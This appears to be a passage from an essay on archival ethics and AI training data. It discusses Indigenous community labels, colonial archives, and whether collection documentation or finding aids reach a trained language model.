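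Some archival tools let communities state their own conditions. Jo and Gebru describe Mukurtu, a system in which Indigenous communities upload their materials, mark sensitive items and choose who may see or share them. The organisation Local Contexts offers Traditional Knowledge Labels that let communities explain, for example, that only women should use certain material or that it belongs to a particular season. These labels are requests rather than licences, and a program that collects training text will usually ignore them. To respect them, a developer would have to check for labels before downloading and ask the community when a label was unclear.

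Colonial archives make this harder, because the people in the records are dead and their descendants may disagree about who should speak for them. A datasheet can at least record whether anyone consulted those descendants.

### Documentation and the trained model

Documentation can help a developer reject a collection, a researcher design a fairer test, or a descendant find out where a family's records have gone. It normally doesn't reach the model, because pretraining uses only the collection's text. Even GPT-NL's risk levels change only how often the model trains on a collection and don't add the reason to the training text.

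Developers can put some of the documentation into the training text as source labels. A chatbot with a search tool could also consult a catalogue when it answers a question. If a user asks for the villagers' petition, it might then report that the archive lists none, provided the catalogue is online and describes the file in enough detail.

Finding aids can also be training text. The Nationaal Archief's online guide to the company papers identifies which records are wholly or largely lost. According to the guide, documents in Jakarta could be used to reconstruct part of the correspondence between the smaller chambers and the colonies. A model trained on the guide could learn about a gap that isn't mentioned in the letters. It could also pick up some of the archivists' assumptions, since, as Smit notes, traditional finding aids for the company's archive often reflect colonial perspectives.
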